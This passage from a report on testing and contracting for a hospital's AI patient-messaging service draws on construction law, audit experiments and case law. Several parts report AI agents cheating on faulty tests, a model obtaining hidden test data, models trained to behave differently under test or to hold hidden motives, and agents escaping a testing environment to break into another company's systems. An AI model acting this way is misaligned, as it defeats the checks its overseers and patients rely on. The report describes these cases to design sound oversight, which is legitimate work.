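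Stating an acceptance criterion helps when the tests measure what the buyer wants. But Vaid's visible tests contained a fault, so meeting the criterion required cheating. Telling single agents that code would be accepted if it passed those tests was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. Hidden tests reduce the reward for merely passing the visible ones. Vaid recommends that a system accept agents' work only after it has passed hidden tests.

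Secret tests can also miss faults. Frochte and Schmidt's five secret experiments confirmed 77 of the 85 simulations that had passed the behaviour test and caught the other eight, which were wrong where the original data were least informative. They missed the motor that created energy because they measured the same quantities as the visible tests.

The hospital group should also treat each set of test messages as known after one use, because the messages pass through the supplier's software and the developer's computers. It can easily choose new messages from its records for every repeat test, though doctors have to mark the answers each time. The system itself may also uncover a test. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a hidden set of tests. Whoever holds the messages must therefore keep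 them, and the expected answers, away from both the supplier and the system.

### Testing the live service

Volkswagen's software was discovered after West Virginia University researchers, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, used portable equipment to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models that met the standard on rollers far exceeded its limits on the road.

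The hospital group can do something similar by marking answers the system has already sent to patients. If it picks them at random from the logs, neither the supplier nor the model can identify in advance which ones the doctors will check. Real messages are also less likely to look like a test. This is a better check than the two-week test announced for September, because a supplier that pays for every message has a reason to use a cheaper model outside the test dates.

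Live testing finds faults only after patients have received the answers, even in a staged release. It also covers few urgent cases.

Replaying old messages before release, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, avoids the risk to patients but may not completely hide the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues replaced up to nine of the last messages in real sessions with text from the model being tested. Traces of the model that produced the original session still influenced whether the session looked like a test. The hospital group should therefore compare the replay with a sample of live answers.

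### Unannounced tests

The group can cover cases that live testing misses by sending invented messages through the ordinary patient connection without telling the supplier when. These can include rare emergencies and attempts to obtain another patient's data. The contract has to permit such tests, and the supplier should be able to examine the results afterwards.

The evidence for this measure is indirect. *Value Leakage* shows that an explicit announcement can change a model's answers, so leaving it out removes one source of distortion. This does not help if the model recognises an invented message from its wording. Messages adapted from real ones would be more convincing than those written from scratch, and testers should send them at ordinary times, not in one batch.

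Unannounced tests also burden the hospital. An invented emergency may take a nurse away from a real patient, and test data must not end up in medical records. If the group sent 20 invented emergencies a month, it would add a tenth to the nurses' urgent work and still need 15 months to collect the 299 cases required to confirm the limit on missed emergencies. Unannounced tests are therefore better for checking whether earlier results were genuine than for replacing the main test.

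### Examining the model's internals

Frochte and Schmidt could discover the impossible motor because the agent had to deliver a readable file. Examining a language model's internal activity might likewise reveal a fault that never appeared in its answers, or show that it had classified its input as a likely test. Researchers can sometimes also change that activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who had trained a model to behave differently in tests. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

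Methods for examining a model's internal activity are still unreliable as an acceptance test. MPT Solutions' *Claude was always thinking ahead now we can read it* describes a trial in which Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time with other tools, and 12–15% of the time after adding a method that translates internal activity into text. Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the translations can contain false claims and need independent confirmation. He also worries that developers could spoil the method by rewarding models for internal activity that looks harmless.

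The hospital group can't run such an examination without the model's weights, but it can check the record of which leaflet the system opened before each answer. The group could use that record to identify the system that never reads its leaflets, but not to tell whether the model had recognised a test. It would have to rely on the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, to find that out.

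## Who tests when the buyer cannot

Plant buyers can face a similar obstacle when they want to inspect equipment during manufacture. The factory may use its own or a licensor's secret methods, or do sensitive work for a government, and the law of its country may restrict the buyer's access. In such cases, UNCITRAL considers inspection possible only by a specialised body that can guarantee confidentiality on terms the owner of the secrets accepts, or that the law allows in.

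An AI buyer could copy this arrangement. A testing firm that the developer trusts could examine the model and report to the hospital group without revealing how the model works. (Government institutes also test some models, but not on behalf of individual buyers.) Getting the developer to agree would be difficult. UNCITRAL warns that subcontractors and suppliers, particularly specialists in high technology, may refuse access, so the main contract may require the contractor to include a right of access in its contracts with them. A turbine maker may accept this to win a large order, but a software firm that buys access to a model on standard terms has little bargaining power to get the same right from the developer.

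The inspection body normally issues a certificate, and the contract can require the contractor to give it to the buyer before acceptance. The contract can also bar the contractor from shipping equipment until a named organisation has certified that it found no defects. The certificate doesn't replace the handover tests. Even if inspectors miss a defect in the factory, the contractor still has to show after completion that the plant is free of defects. In the same way, a clean report on the model should not excuse the hospital group's supplier from testing the complete system on patients' messages.

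### Engineers who certify

UNCITRAL also describes a consulting engineer, whom the buyer hires for technical advice. The contract may authorise this engineer to decide some matters independently of the buyer, such as certifying whether the completion or performance tests succeeded. The contract should then require the engineer to be impartial and to apply its terms rather than a personal idea of fairness. Either side might be able to challenge a decision in arbitration, while complying with it in the meantime.

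The Engineer in FIDIC's Red and Yellow Books has this mixed role. The buyer appoints and pays the Engineer, who generally acts for the buyer but must be neutral when deciding claims. The Engineer also issues the Taking-Over Certificate. Because the Engineer has a contract only with the buyer, a contractor may have no claim against the Engineer for a careless decision. In *Pacific Associates v Baxter* (1990), the English Court of Appeal held that an engineer owed the contractor no duty of care for its financial losses, partly because the contractor could go to arbitration against the buyer.

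A contractor may well doubt that an engineer the buyer chose and pays can switch from protecting the buyer to judging fairly between the two sides. UNCITRAL considers having each side appoint an engineer, or having the buyer hire one engineer for advice and another for independent decisions, but expects both arrangements to be cumbersome. It prefers to give the contractor a say in choosing the engineer. If the two sides can't agree, a third person can choose.

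An engineer of this kind does not solve the problem of secrecy. UNCITRAL suggests that the contractor give the engineer the same information and access that it owes the buyer. If the hospital group hired an AI expert on these terms, the expert would understand more than the group but have no more access to the model.

Banks that finance a power station usually want their own independent engineer. The project company pays the fee, but the engineer's duty is to the banks. The engineer reviews the design and the contracts, visits the site, confirms progress before the banks release each part of the loan, and often attends the performance tests. The loan agreement provides for this access, and the project company must get matching rights from the contractor. The banks lose money if the plant cannot earn enough to repay them, so they have little reason to want a flattering report. But they care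 mainly about repayment, and a profitable plant can still be dangerous to its neighbours.

The hospital group's closest equivalent to the bank may be its liability insurer, which would have to pay if the system harmed patients. The insurer could make approval by its own tester a condition of cover. A supplier might agree to this even if it would refuse the same request from a single customer.

### Four kinds of access

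An AI tester may have one or more of these kinds of access:

| What the tester can examine | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How often the system fails on the messages tried, and whether some groups of patients get worse answers | Why it fails, and how it handles very different messages |
| The model's internals | Signs of deception or of recognising a test that do not appear in the answers | Whether those signs mean the same thing in new situations |
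| Training records and internal documents | What the developer trained the model on, and which faults it already knew about | How the finished system behaves in the buyer's hands |
| The live system | What happens to real patients, including the part that staff play | Causes inside the model, and anything nobody recorded |

Researchers often call the first two black-box and white-box access, but they use "grey-box" for different kinds of access in between. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for access to a running system's logs and prompts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to a model's internal states, plus permission to train the model further. "Grey-box access" in a contract could therefore mean either, so the parties should list what the tester will receive.

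Even a tester who can question the system and read its answers may have too little access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that results depend on the tester's techniques for drawing out a behaviour, and limits on use may leave the tester with too few answers for a statistically significant result. The hospital group's tester needs about 30,000 answers to check the limit on severe errors, so the contract should guarantee at least that many queries.

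### What more access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of extra access by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditing network was.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models for the task. With a fairly large auditing network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap can run from 0 to 1. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the auditor can calculate the averages from the model's outputs. The hospital group could likewise find out, without the developer's help, whether patients writing in a second language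 get worse answers.

In another task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries it used. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.69, where 1 would be perfect detection. A written answer to a patient contains far more information than a yes or no, so a hospital's tester would be less limited. But the experiment shows that more queries can't expose a substitution if the outputs contain no evidence of it.

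The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92. With full access and all the data, the auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but 0.67 on other kinds, and more training data often lowered the second score. Auditors with internal access therefore can't be relied on to detect deception that nobody anticipated.

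Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team with only API access did not.

Outside testers rarely get that much. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that companies often won't promise to keep a tester's questions out of their training data, and training on those questions could spoil later tests. The terms can be narrow even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation that took place after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

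### Suppliers' accounts of themselves

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results among the evidence an auditor may receive besides the model. Most buyers get only the supplier's summary. The vendor fact sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues studied show how little such a summary may contain.

The 39 sheets were those that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition of US state and local governments by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored each sheet from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy organisation. They also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies.

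Only seven sheets earned the top score on training data. None of the reported performance results came from a publicly available dataset, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. Some vendors answered the question about performance with a business result, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in the time staff spent writing reports.

The interviews help explain the gaps. Vendors feared that competitors could obtain their answers through public records laws, and one called its methods "our edge". Vendors that built on another company's model often lacked access to the information they were supposed to disclose. Officials admitted that their agencies might not be able to interpret detailed technical answers. The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete, and Kuehnert and colleagues advise it not to base a quality certificate on the sheets alone.

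The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends making fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. In its analysis of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, only 5.3% of provisions dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Requiring fact sheets would probably reduce the number of blank answers, but vendors still could not describe training data they had never seen, and someone would still have to check the answers. Vendors might answer more frankly on a confidential sheet that only an independent tester could read than on a public one, for the same reason that a factory may admit an inspection body but not the buyer.

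### What the organisation using a system may not know

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a developer's own teams have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests. An organisation that has run a system for years should therefore have valuable evidence, but only if it has kept records.

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026), of the auditing firm Eticas, audited how Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, used the commercial hiring platform TalentClue. Agency staff searched for candidates on the platform, then drew up shortlists for employers. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

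TalentClue's vendor gave neither the agency nor the auditor its matching rules, the weight of each factor or any fairness tests it had run. Neither could tell whether the platform matched exact words or looked for similar meanings. The agency itself could have recorded which keywords and filters its staff used, which candidates the platform left out and why staff rejected candidates, but nobody did. It also did not systematically find out what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer.

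For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women reached a shortlist compared with 11.9% of men. The ratio is 0.76, below the 0.80 that US guidelines treat as a sign of possible discrimination. This gap was not visible in the overall results, where women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the data. Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether the platform, the staff or the pool of candidates caused these differences, or whether someone had removed the older candidates from the dataset. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, which might explain part of the gap between men and women.

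The hospital group cannot force the developer to open its model, but it can keep better records than Barcelona Activa did. From the first day of the trial, it should log each message, the version of the model and its instructions, the leaflet the system opened, the draft and any changes staff made. It should also record which messages the system passed to a nurse and what the nurse decided. Without this last item, an auditor who later finds that some patients waited too long might be unable to tell whether the system or the nurse was responsible.

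### Who chooses and pays the tester

A tester with full access may still have a reason to report good results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Among other safeguards, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and may lose its licence for false reports. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all agreed that the audits were unreliable.

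Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the usual system. For the other group, they made these changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was often less than a proper audit cost.
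- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors also reported suspiciously many readings just within the limit:

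| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their own auditors | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with assigned auditors | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the researchers had assigned them, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. Plants with assigned auditors also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

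Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat measurements are a weak incentive if a plant can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

No regulator assigns the tester in a private AI contract, but the two sides could imitate the arrangement. The hospital group and its supplier could agree on five qualified testing firms, draw one by lot and put a fixed fee into a separate account before the tests begin. A second team of doctors could then re-mark a random 20% of the answers. If the testing firm had overlooked ten moderate errors, this sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the firm had overlooked just one severe error, the sample would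 have only a 20% chance of including it, so the second team should re-mark every answer on the most dangerous subjects, such as chest pain.

The comparison with pollution has limits. A second instrument can confirm a pollution reading, but two honest doctors may disagree about the AI system's answer. The contract should therefore penalise a tester for a pattern of leniency, not for individual disagreements. Also, if the hospital group has already announced the new service, it may want a pass almost as much as the supplier does. Both sides would then prefer a lenient tester, and the patients have no say in the choice.

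The parties should also agree in advance that the tester will deliver every report, including those on failed tests. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which only 5% had published an audit, and 96% of the published audits showed passing results. Employers with worse results may have kept them private.

### Checking files instead of products

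An honest tester can also examine the wrong thing. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its approved design. PIP paid a German certification company, TÜV Rheinland, which had certified PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. The French regulator exposed the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

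A patient sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that the company was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. EU medical device law has since made surprise inspections compulsory.

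The Gujarat reforms would not have been enough to prevent this. They gave auditors a reason to report their measurements honestly, but PIP's certifier had not measured the silicone. An AI supplier could commit a similar fraud by switching to a cheaper model after certification. An auditor could check for this by comparing the version on the certificate with the model developer's invoices, which should show which models the supplier has paid for.

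### Private AI certificates

A buyer who sees an AI certificate should find out whether the certifier tested a system or examined an organisation's procedures. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and handling of risk. A companion standard sets requirements for certifiers, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes its aim as making them competent, consistent and reliable. BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) reports that the British certification body certified a defence supplier under ISO/IEC 42001 after auditing its AI governance.

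Such an audit can show that a supplier has a procedure for investigating complaints, and perhaps that staff follow it. It does not measure how often a particular system gives dangerous advice, so a certified supplier's system could still fail the hospital group's performance tests.

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, combines tests of the agent itself with an audit of the supplier's policies and controls, according to BSI, which carries out the audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which created the standard, runs the technical tests. KBEW 98 Country's *Schellman Becomes the First Accredited Auditor for AIUC-1*, a press release, describes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter.

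AIUC also helps suppliers to pass. Schellman, which audits suppliers against the standard, says AIUC's team looks for gaps in a supplier's safeguards and works with the supplier to close them. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. This help may well make the agent safer, but the company testing it has then also advised on how to fix it. AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, so it could lose money if it approves a dangerous agent that it insures. Like the bank, it therefore has some interest in an accurate report, although it also earns money from the suppliers it certifies.

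An AIUC-1 certificate would give the hospital group better evidence about deliberate attacks than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its evidence about ordinary medical errors would be much weaker, because the tests use hostile scenarios, which are not a random sample of patients' messages. A supplier can also meet some of AIUC-1's requirements with documents alone. Before relying on the certificate, the group should check which agent, model version, tools and data it covers, and ask for the latest quarterly test results.

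## What the supplier still owes after acceptance

If the hospital group accepts its system on 7 May and finds a dangerous fault in August, it can no longer reject the system, and it may have lost its right to terminate the contract over defects. It can still require a repair during the defects period, an agreed time after handover in which the supplier must correct faults at its own cost.

UNCITRAL lists remedies for defects the buyer discovers after acceptance. The buyer first asks for a repair and sets a further deadline. If the contractor misses that deadline, the buyer may reduce the price or hire another firm at the contractor's expense and risk. If nobody can cure the defect, the buyer gets a lower price, based on what the plant would be worth with and without the defect. The list does not include termination. Since a discount does not protect patients, an AI contract should let the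 buyer terminate after acceptance if the supplier cannot cure a breach of a safety criterion.

### Repairs during the defects period

The buyer must report each defect in writing as soon as it can. If it reports late but within the period, the contract may make it pay for any loss the delay caused or take away its remedies altogether. The first rule is safer for the hospital group, whose staff may need weeks to recognise that several odd answers have a common cause.

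If the two sides disagree about whose fault a defect is, UNCITRAL suggests that the contractor should still repair it as fast as possible, and receive a reasonable price if the contractor later turns out not to be liable. This rule would suit an AI contract well, because patients would not have to wait while the hospital, the supplier and the model developer argued about who was at fault.

Under FIDIC's Yellow Book, the contractor pays for a repair if the cause is its design, materials or workmanship, or another breach of contract. It also pays if the buyer's staff ran the plant badly because the contractor's training or manuals were poor. By the same rule, if nurses ignored an AI system's warnings because the supplier had taught them to, the supplier would have to put that right.

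The Engineer can order the contractor to search for the cause of a defect. If the contractor turns out not to be responsible, the buyer pays the contractor for the search, plus a profit. With an AI system, the search may not find the cause, since the supplier cannot examine the model's weights. The contract should specify who pays in that case, preferably the supplier, because it selected the model.

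After a repair, the contractor has seven days to propose repeat tests, and the Engineer can order different ones. The contractor may consult the plant's operating records, subject to the buyer's reasonable security restrictions. For an AI system in a hospital, the equivalent records are patients' messages, so the parties should agree in advance how the supplier may access them.

If a defect makes the plant unusable, the buyer can have the defects period extended by up to two years. Suppose the hospital group's period runs for a year from 7 May 2027, and a defect forces the group to switch the system off for six weeks in the autumn. The period would then end six weeks later, on 18 June 2028.

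FIDIC places acceptance later than UNCITRAL does. Under the Yellow Book, only the Performance Certificate counts as acceptance of the works, and the Engineer issues it after the defects period, once the contractor has finished all repairs. This timing suits AI because the hospital group would have seen about 600,000 messages before giving its final approval. But if the Engineer does not issue the certificate within the 28 days allowed, it is deemed issued 28 days after that deadline, so a buyer who forgets the date may accept a system by doing nothing.

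### Hidden faults and time limits

A latent defect is a fault present at handover that a reasonable inspection would not have found. The system that answers from its training instead of reading the hospital's leaflets has a latent defect, which appears only when a leaflet changes.

Under some laws, a buyer loses its remedies for defects it should have discovered at take-over or acceptance. UNCITRAL advises buyers to exclude this rule in the contract where the law allows. Otherwise, the hospital group's supplier could argue that better tests in April would have exposed the fault.

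The contract may also free the contractor from liability for defects the buyer reports after the defects period. The law may make an exception if the contractor knew of the defect at acceptance and fraudulently concealed it. To rely on this exception, a buyer needs the supplier's test records. The developer may have known about a fault that the supplier did not know about.

The Yellow Book is less strict. Each side remains liable for any obligation it has not performed when the Performance Certificate is issued. The contractor is not liable for defects in plant that occur more than two years after the defects period ends, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence, or where the law forbids the limit. If a contract sets no time limit for claims, English law normally allows six years from the breach to bring one, or twelve if the contract is a deed.

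A long defects period helps only if somebody notices the faults, and patients may not. If the group stops marking answers in May, it could reach the end of the period without reporting any faults.

### Retained money and bonds

A contractor that has received the full price has little reason to return quickly to fix defects, so many buyers keep part of each payment, known as retention money. Under the Yellow Book, the contractor can claim half of it after take-over and the other half after the defects period. The Engineer can hold back the estimated cost of any unfinished repairs. With a price of $2 million and a retention of 5%, the hospital group would hold $100,000 until take-over, then $50,000 until the defects period ended.

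The contractor may also have to provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer. Under a monetary guarantee, the guarantor pays the buyer up to a fixed sum. Under a performance bond, the guarantor can choose to have the work finished or repaired instead. UNCITRAL warns that outside repair may be impossible if only the contractor knows the technology. This is a serious problem when an AI system depends on one supplier's software and one developer's model, so money would probably be more useful to the hospital group than a promise of repair.

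Guarantees also differ in what the buyer has to prove. A first-demand guarantee pays when the buyer states that the contractor has failed to perform. UNCITRAL notes that buyers often lack the technical knowledge to prove a failure, which makes this form attractive for AI. However, a contractor that fears an unjustified demand may raise its price or agree only to a small sum. A performance bond usually requires proof but may cover a larger amount.

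The parties can also agree that the guarantor pays when an independent third party, such as the hospital group's tester, certifies the failure. The group would then not need to prove why the system failed, and the supplier would not have to take the group's word that it did.

UNCITRAL considers it acceptable to reduce a guarantee at acceptance, because the tests will have shown that the plant has no serious defects. That reason is weaker for an AI system, because its tests leave more doubt. The hospital group should keep the full guarantee until the defects period ends, and check the guarantee's expiry date whenever it extends that period.

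### MT Højgaard v E.ON

A contractor can follow the agreed standard carefully and still owe the buyer a repair. In the leading English case, MT Højgaard designed and installed the foundations of two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth, for two companies in the E.ON energy group.

Each foundation had a steel pile just over four metres wide. A steel sleeve weighing about 120 tonnes fitted over the top of the pile, and grout filled the gap between them. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment, published by The National Archives, friction between the grout and the steel held the connection together. Designers can strengthen it by adding shear keys, which are small projections on the steel. MT Højgaard left them out because its calculations showed that friction would be enough.

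The calculations followed J101, an international standard published by the Norwegian certification agency Det Norske Veritas (DNV). One equation used the height of the irregularities on the steel surface, which J101 set at 0.00037 times the radius of the pile. For a radius of two metres, that is 0.74 millimetres. J101's value was about ten times too high, so the equation greatly overestimated the strength of the connection.

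The contract also required an independent check of the design. MT Højgaard appointed DNV, the organisation that had made the error, and DNV approved the design.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2006 | E.ON and MT Højgaard sign the contract. |
| February 2009 | MT Højgaard completes the works. |
| Late summer 2009 | After similar connections fail at a wind farm called Egmond aan Zee, DNV finds the error. |
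| 28 September 2009 | DNV warns the industry. |
| April 2010 | The sleeves at Robin Rigg begin to slip down the piles. |
| April 2014 | The High Court holds MT Højgaard liable. |
| April 2015 | The Court of Appeal reverses this decision. |
| 3 August 2017 | The Supreme Court rules for E.ON. |

The two sides agreed that the repairs cost €26.25 million and left the courts to decide who should pay. The High Court judge found that MT Højgaard had not been negligent. But the contract required the works to be fit for purpose, which it defined by reference to E.ON's technical requirements. Under those requirements, the design had to "ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect". The Court of Appeal thought this sentence "too slender a thread" to support such a heavy obligation.

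The Supreme Court disagreed unanimously. In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*, Lord Neuberger (2017) rejected the argument that the 20-year requirement conflicted with the duty to follow J101. The technical requirements were expressly minimum requirements, and they made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design needed something stricter. MT Højgaard could have assumed a smoother surface than the one in J101 without breaching the contract. Where two requirements differed, it had to meet the more demanding one.

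Neuberger also relied on older cases. In an 1886 Court of Appeal case, a firm had agreed to cast 15 iron cylinders to the buyer's plans and had promised that they would withstand a certain pressure. The firm was liable even though the plans made a flaw unavoidable. Neuberger concluded that courts generally enforce a promised result even if the buyer specified or approved the design, although each case depends on the wording of the contract.

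E.ON was also lucky that the sleeves began to slip about 14 months after completion, because the contract had a defects period of 24 months and ruled out other remedies except in cases of misconduct. Neuberger accepted that a claim about a failure that appeared after that period would normally have been barred. He was inclined to read the 20-year term as a promise about the design, which gave E.ON 24 months to discover that the design would not last.

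### Benchmarks and promised results

AI certificates often rely on a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, which can contain errors, as J101 did. Suppose the hospital group's contract requires only a score of 90% on a public set of medical questions, and the answer key is wrong about a common drug interaction. A system that has learned the wrong answer would pass, and the group would have no claim under that criterion if it misled a patient.

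The group should also require a result, such as its limit of one moderate error in 1,000 answers to real patients. The contract should state that benchmarks and standards are minimum requirements and that the stricter requirement applies, so that the supplier cannot use a good benchmark score to excuse exceeding the limit.

Buyers should also ask who wrote the standard behind a certificate. Like DNV, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both writes a standard, AIUC-1, and tests against it. A second tester using its own test messages would be more likely to notice a mistake in the standard.

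A promised result can allow for some failures, as the hospital group's error limits do. J101's target was an annual probability of failure between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, or between 0.2% and 0.02% over 20 years. Neuberger thought that, if the term was a promise about design life, it should allow for this risk.

An AI supplier may still refuse to promise a result. Building's *A fitness for purpose obligation has been ratified by the highest court* says negotiators strongly resist such promises, except perhaps in process engineering. One common reason is that the contractor's insurance may not cover them. If the contractor cannot pay either, the buyer is left with defective works and no compensation. A small software firm's promise to the hospital group could be worth very little unless a guarantee or insurance backs it.

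### When the fault is a tendency

UNCITRAL defines a defect as a failure of the works to match their description in the contract. If a pump does not deliver the specified flow, both sides can identify the defective part and replace it. An AI system that gives too many wrong answers may have no defective part to replace, and one wrong answer does not prove a breach if the contract allows one in 1,000 answers to be wrong.

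Acceptance also tends to shift the burden of proof from the supplier, who had to show that the error rate was low enough, to the buyer, who usually has to show that it is too high. The parties can avoid many disputes by agreeing on how many errors count as a defect.

For example, the hospital group's doctors could mark 5,000 answers every three months and report a defect if they found ten or more moderate errors. A system exactly at the error-rate limit would make five on average.

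| True rate of moderate errors | Chance of ten or more in 5,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the limit) | 3% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 54% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 93% |

Over four checks a year, a system at the limit would have about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm. The supplier could ask for a second sample before it has to act. This would cut the chance of a false alarm at each check to about 0.1%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a system at twice the limit from 54% to 29%. While the doctors mark the second sample, staff should approve the answers again.

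Some faults should count as defects whatever the system's average score. If the system gives the wrong maximum dose of one medicine whenever a patient asks about it, the fault is dangerous and easy to reproduce, even if few patients take that medicine. Showing one patient another's records should also count as a defect, even if it happens only once.

UNCITRAL suggests letting the contractor choose how to repair a defect. An AI supplier might change the instructions, add a filter or switch to another model. It might also make the system refuse every question about medicines, so the repaired system should have to meet the limit on refusals as well as the limits on errors.

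### What AI suppliers promise

The broad disclaimers Morgan Lewis described show that many AI suppliers promise much less than this. Large firms that offer AI agents to their own clients may take a similar position. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Software contracts also commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. Caps at two levels can leave the buyer with most of the loss. In an invented example, the hospital group pays its supplier $400,000 a year, the supplier pays the model developer $60,000, and each contract caps liability at a year's fees. If a fault in the model costs the group $1 million, the group recovers $400,000 from the supplier and bears the other $600,000. The supplier recovers at most $60,000 from the developer.

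An indemnity, a promise to cover claims by outsiders, can fill part of this gap. Software suppliers often give one for copyright claims. The hospital group needs one for claims by injured patients, with a cap high enough to cover several serious injuries.

### Patients' claims in the European Union

Injured patients have not signed the contract, so they may have claims that its terms do not limit. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 extends product liability to software, including AI, so an injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. Inside Privacy lists psychological harm and property damage of any amount among the losses covered. ActuIA explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable in this way for harm to people, but not for lost money.

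The directive originally covered products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction changed the date to 8 December. The directive would cover the hospital group's system, which starts in March 2027, if the group were in the EU.

| | The hospital group's contract claim | A patient's claim under the directive |
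|---|---|---|
| What the claimant must show | A breach of the contract | A defect, harm and a causal link, some of which a court may presume |
| What it can cover | Repair, a price reduction or agreed damages | Injury, and damage to private property or data |
| Time limit | The defects period and any other limit in the contract | Three years from when the patient should have known, and normally no more than ten years after the product reached the market (25 for latent injuries) |
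| Can the supplier exclude it by contract? | Often | No |

A passed acceptance test would not defeat a patient's claim. Under the directive, the claim depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and patients never agreed to tolerate five severe errors a month.

Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules help patients who cannot inspect the model. A supplier might still argue that a wrong answer is only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The argument is weaker for AI systems because the directive expressly covers software, but courts have yet to decide it.

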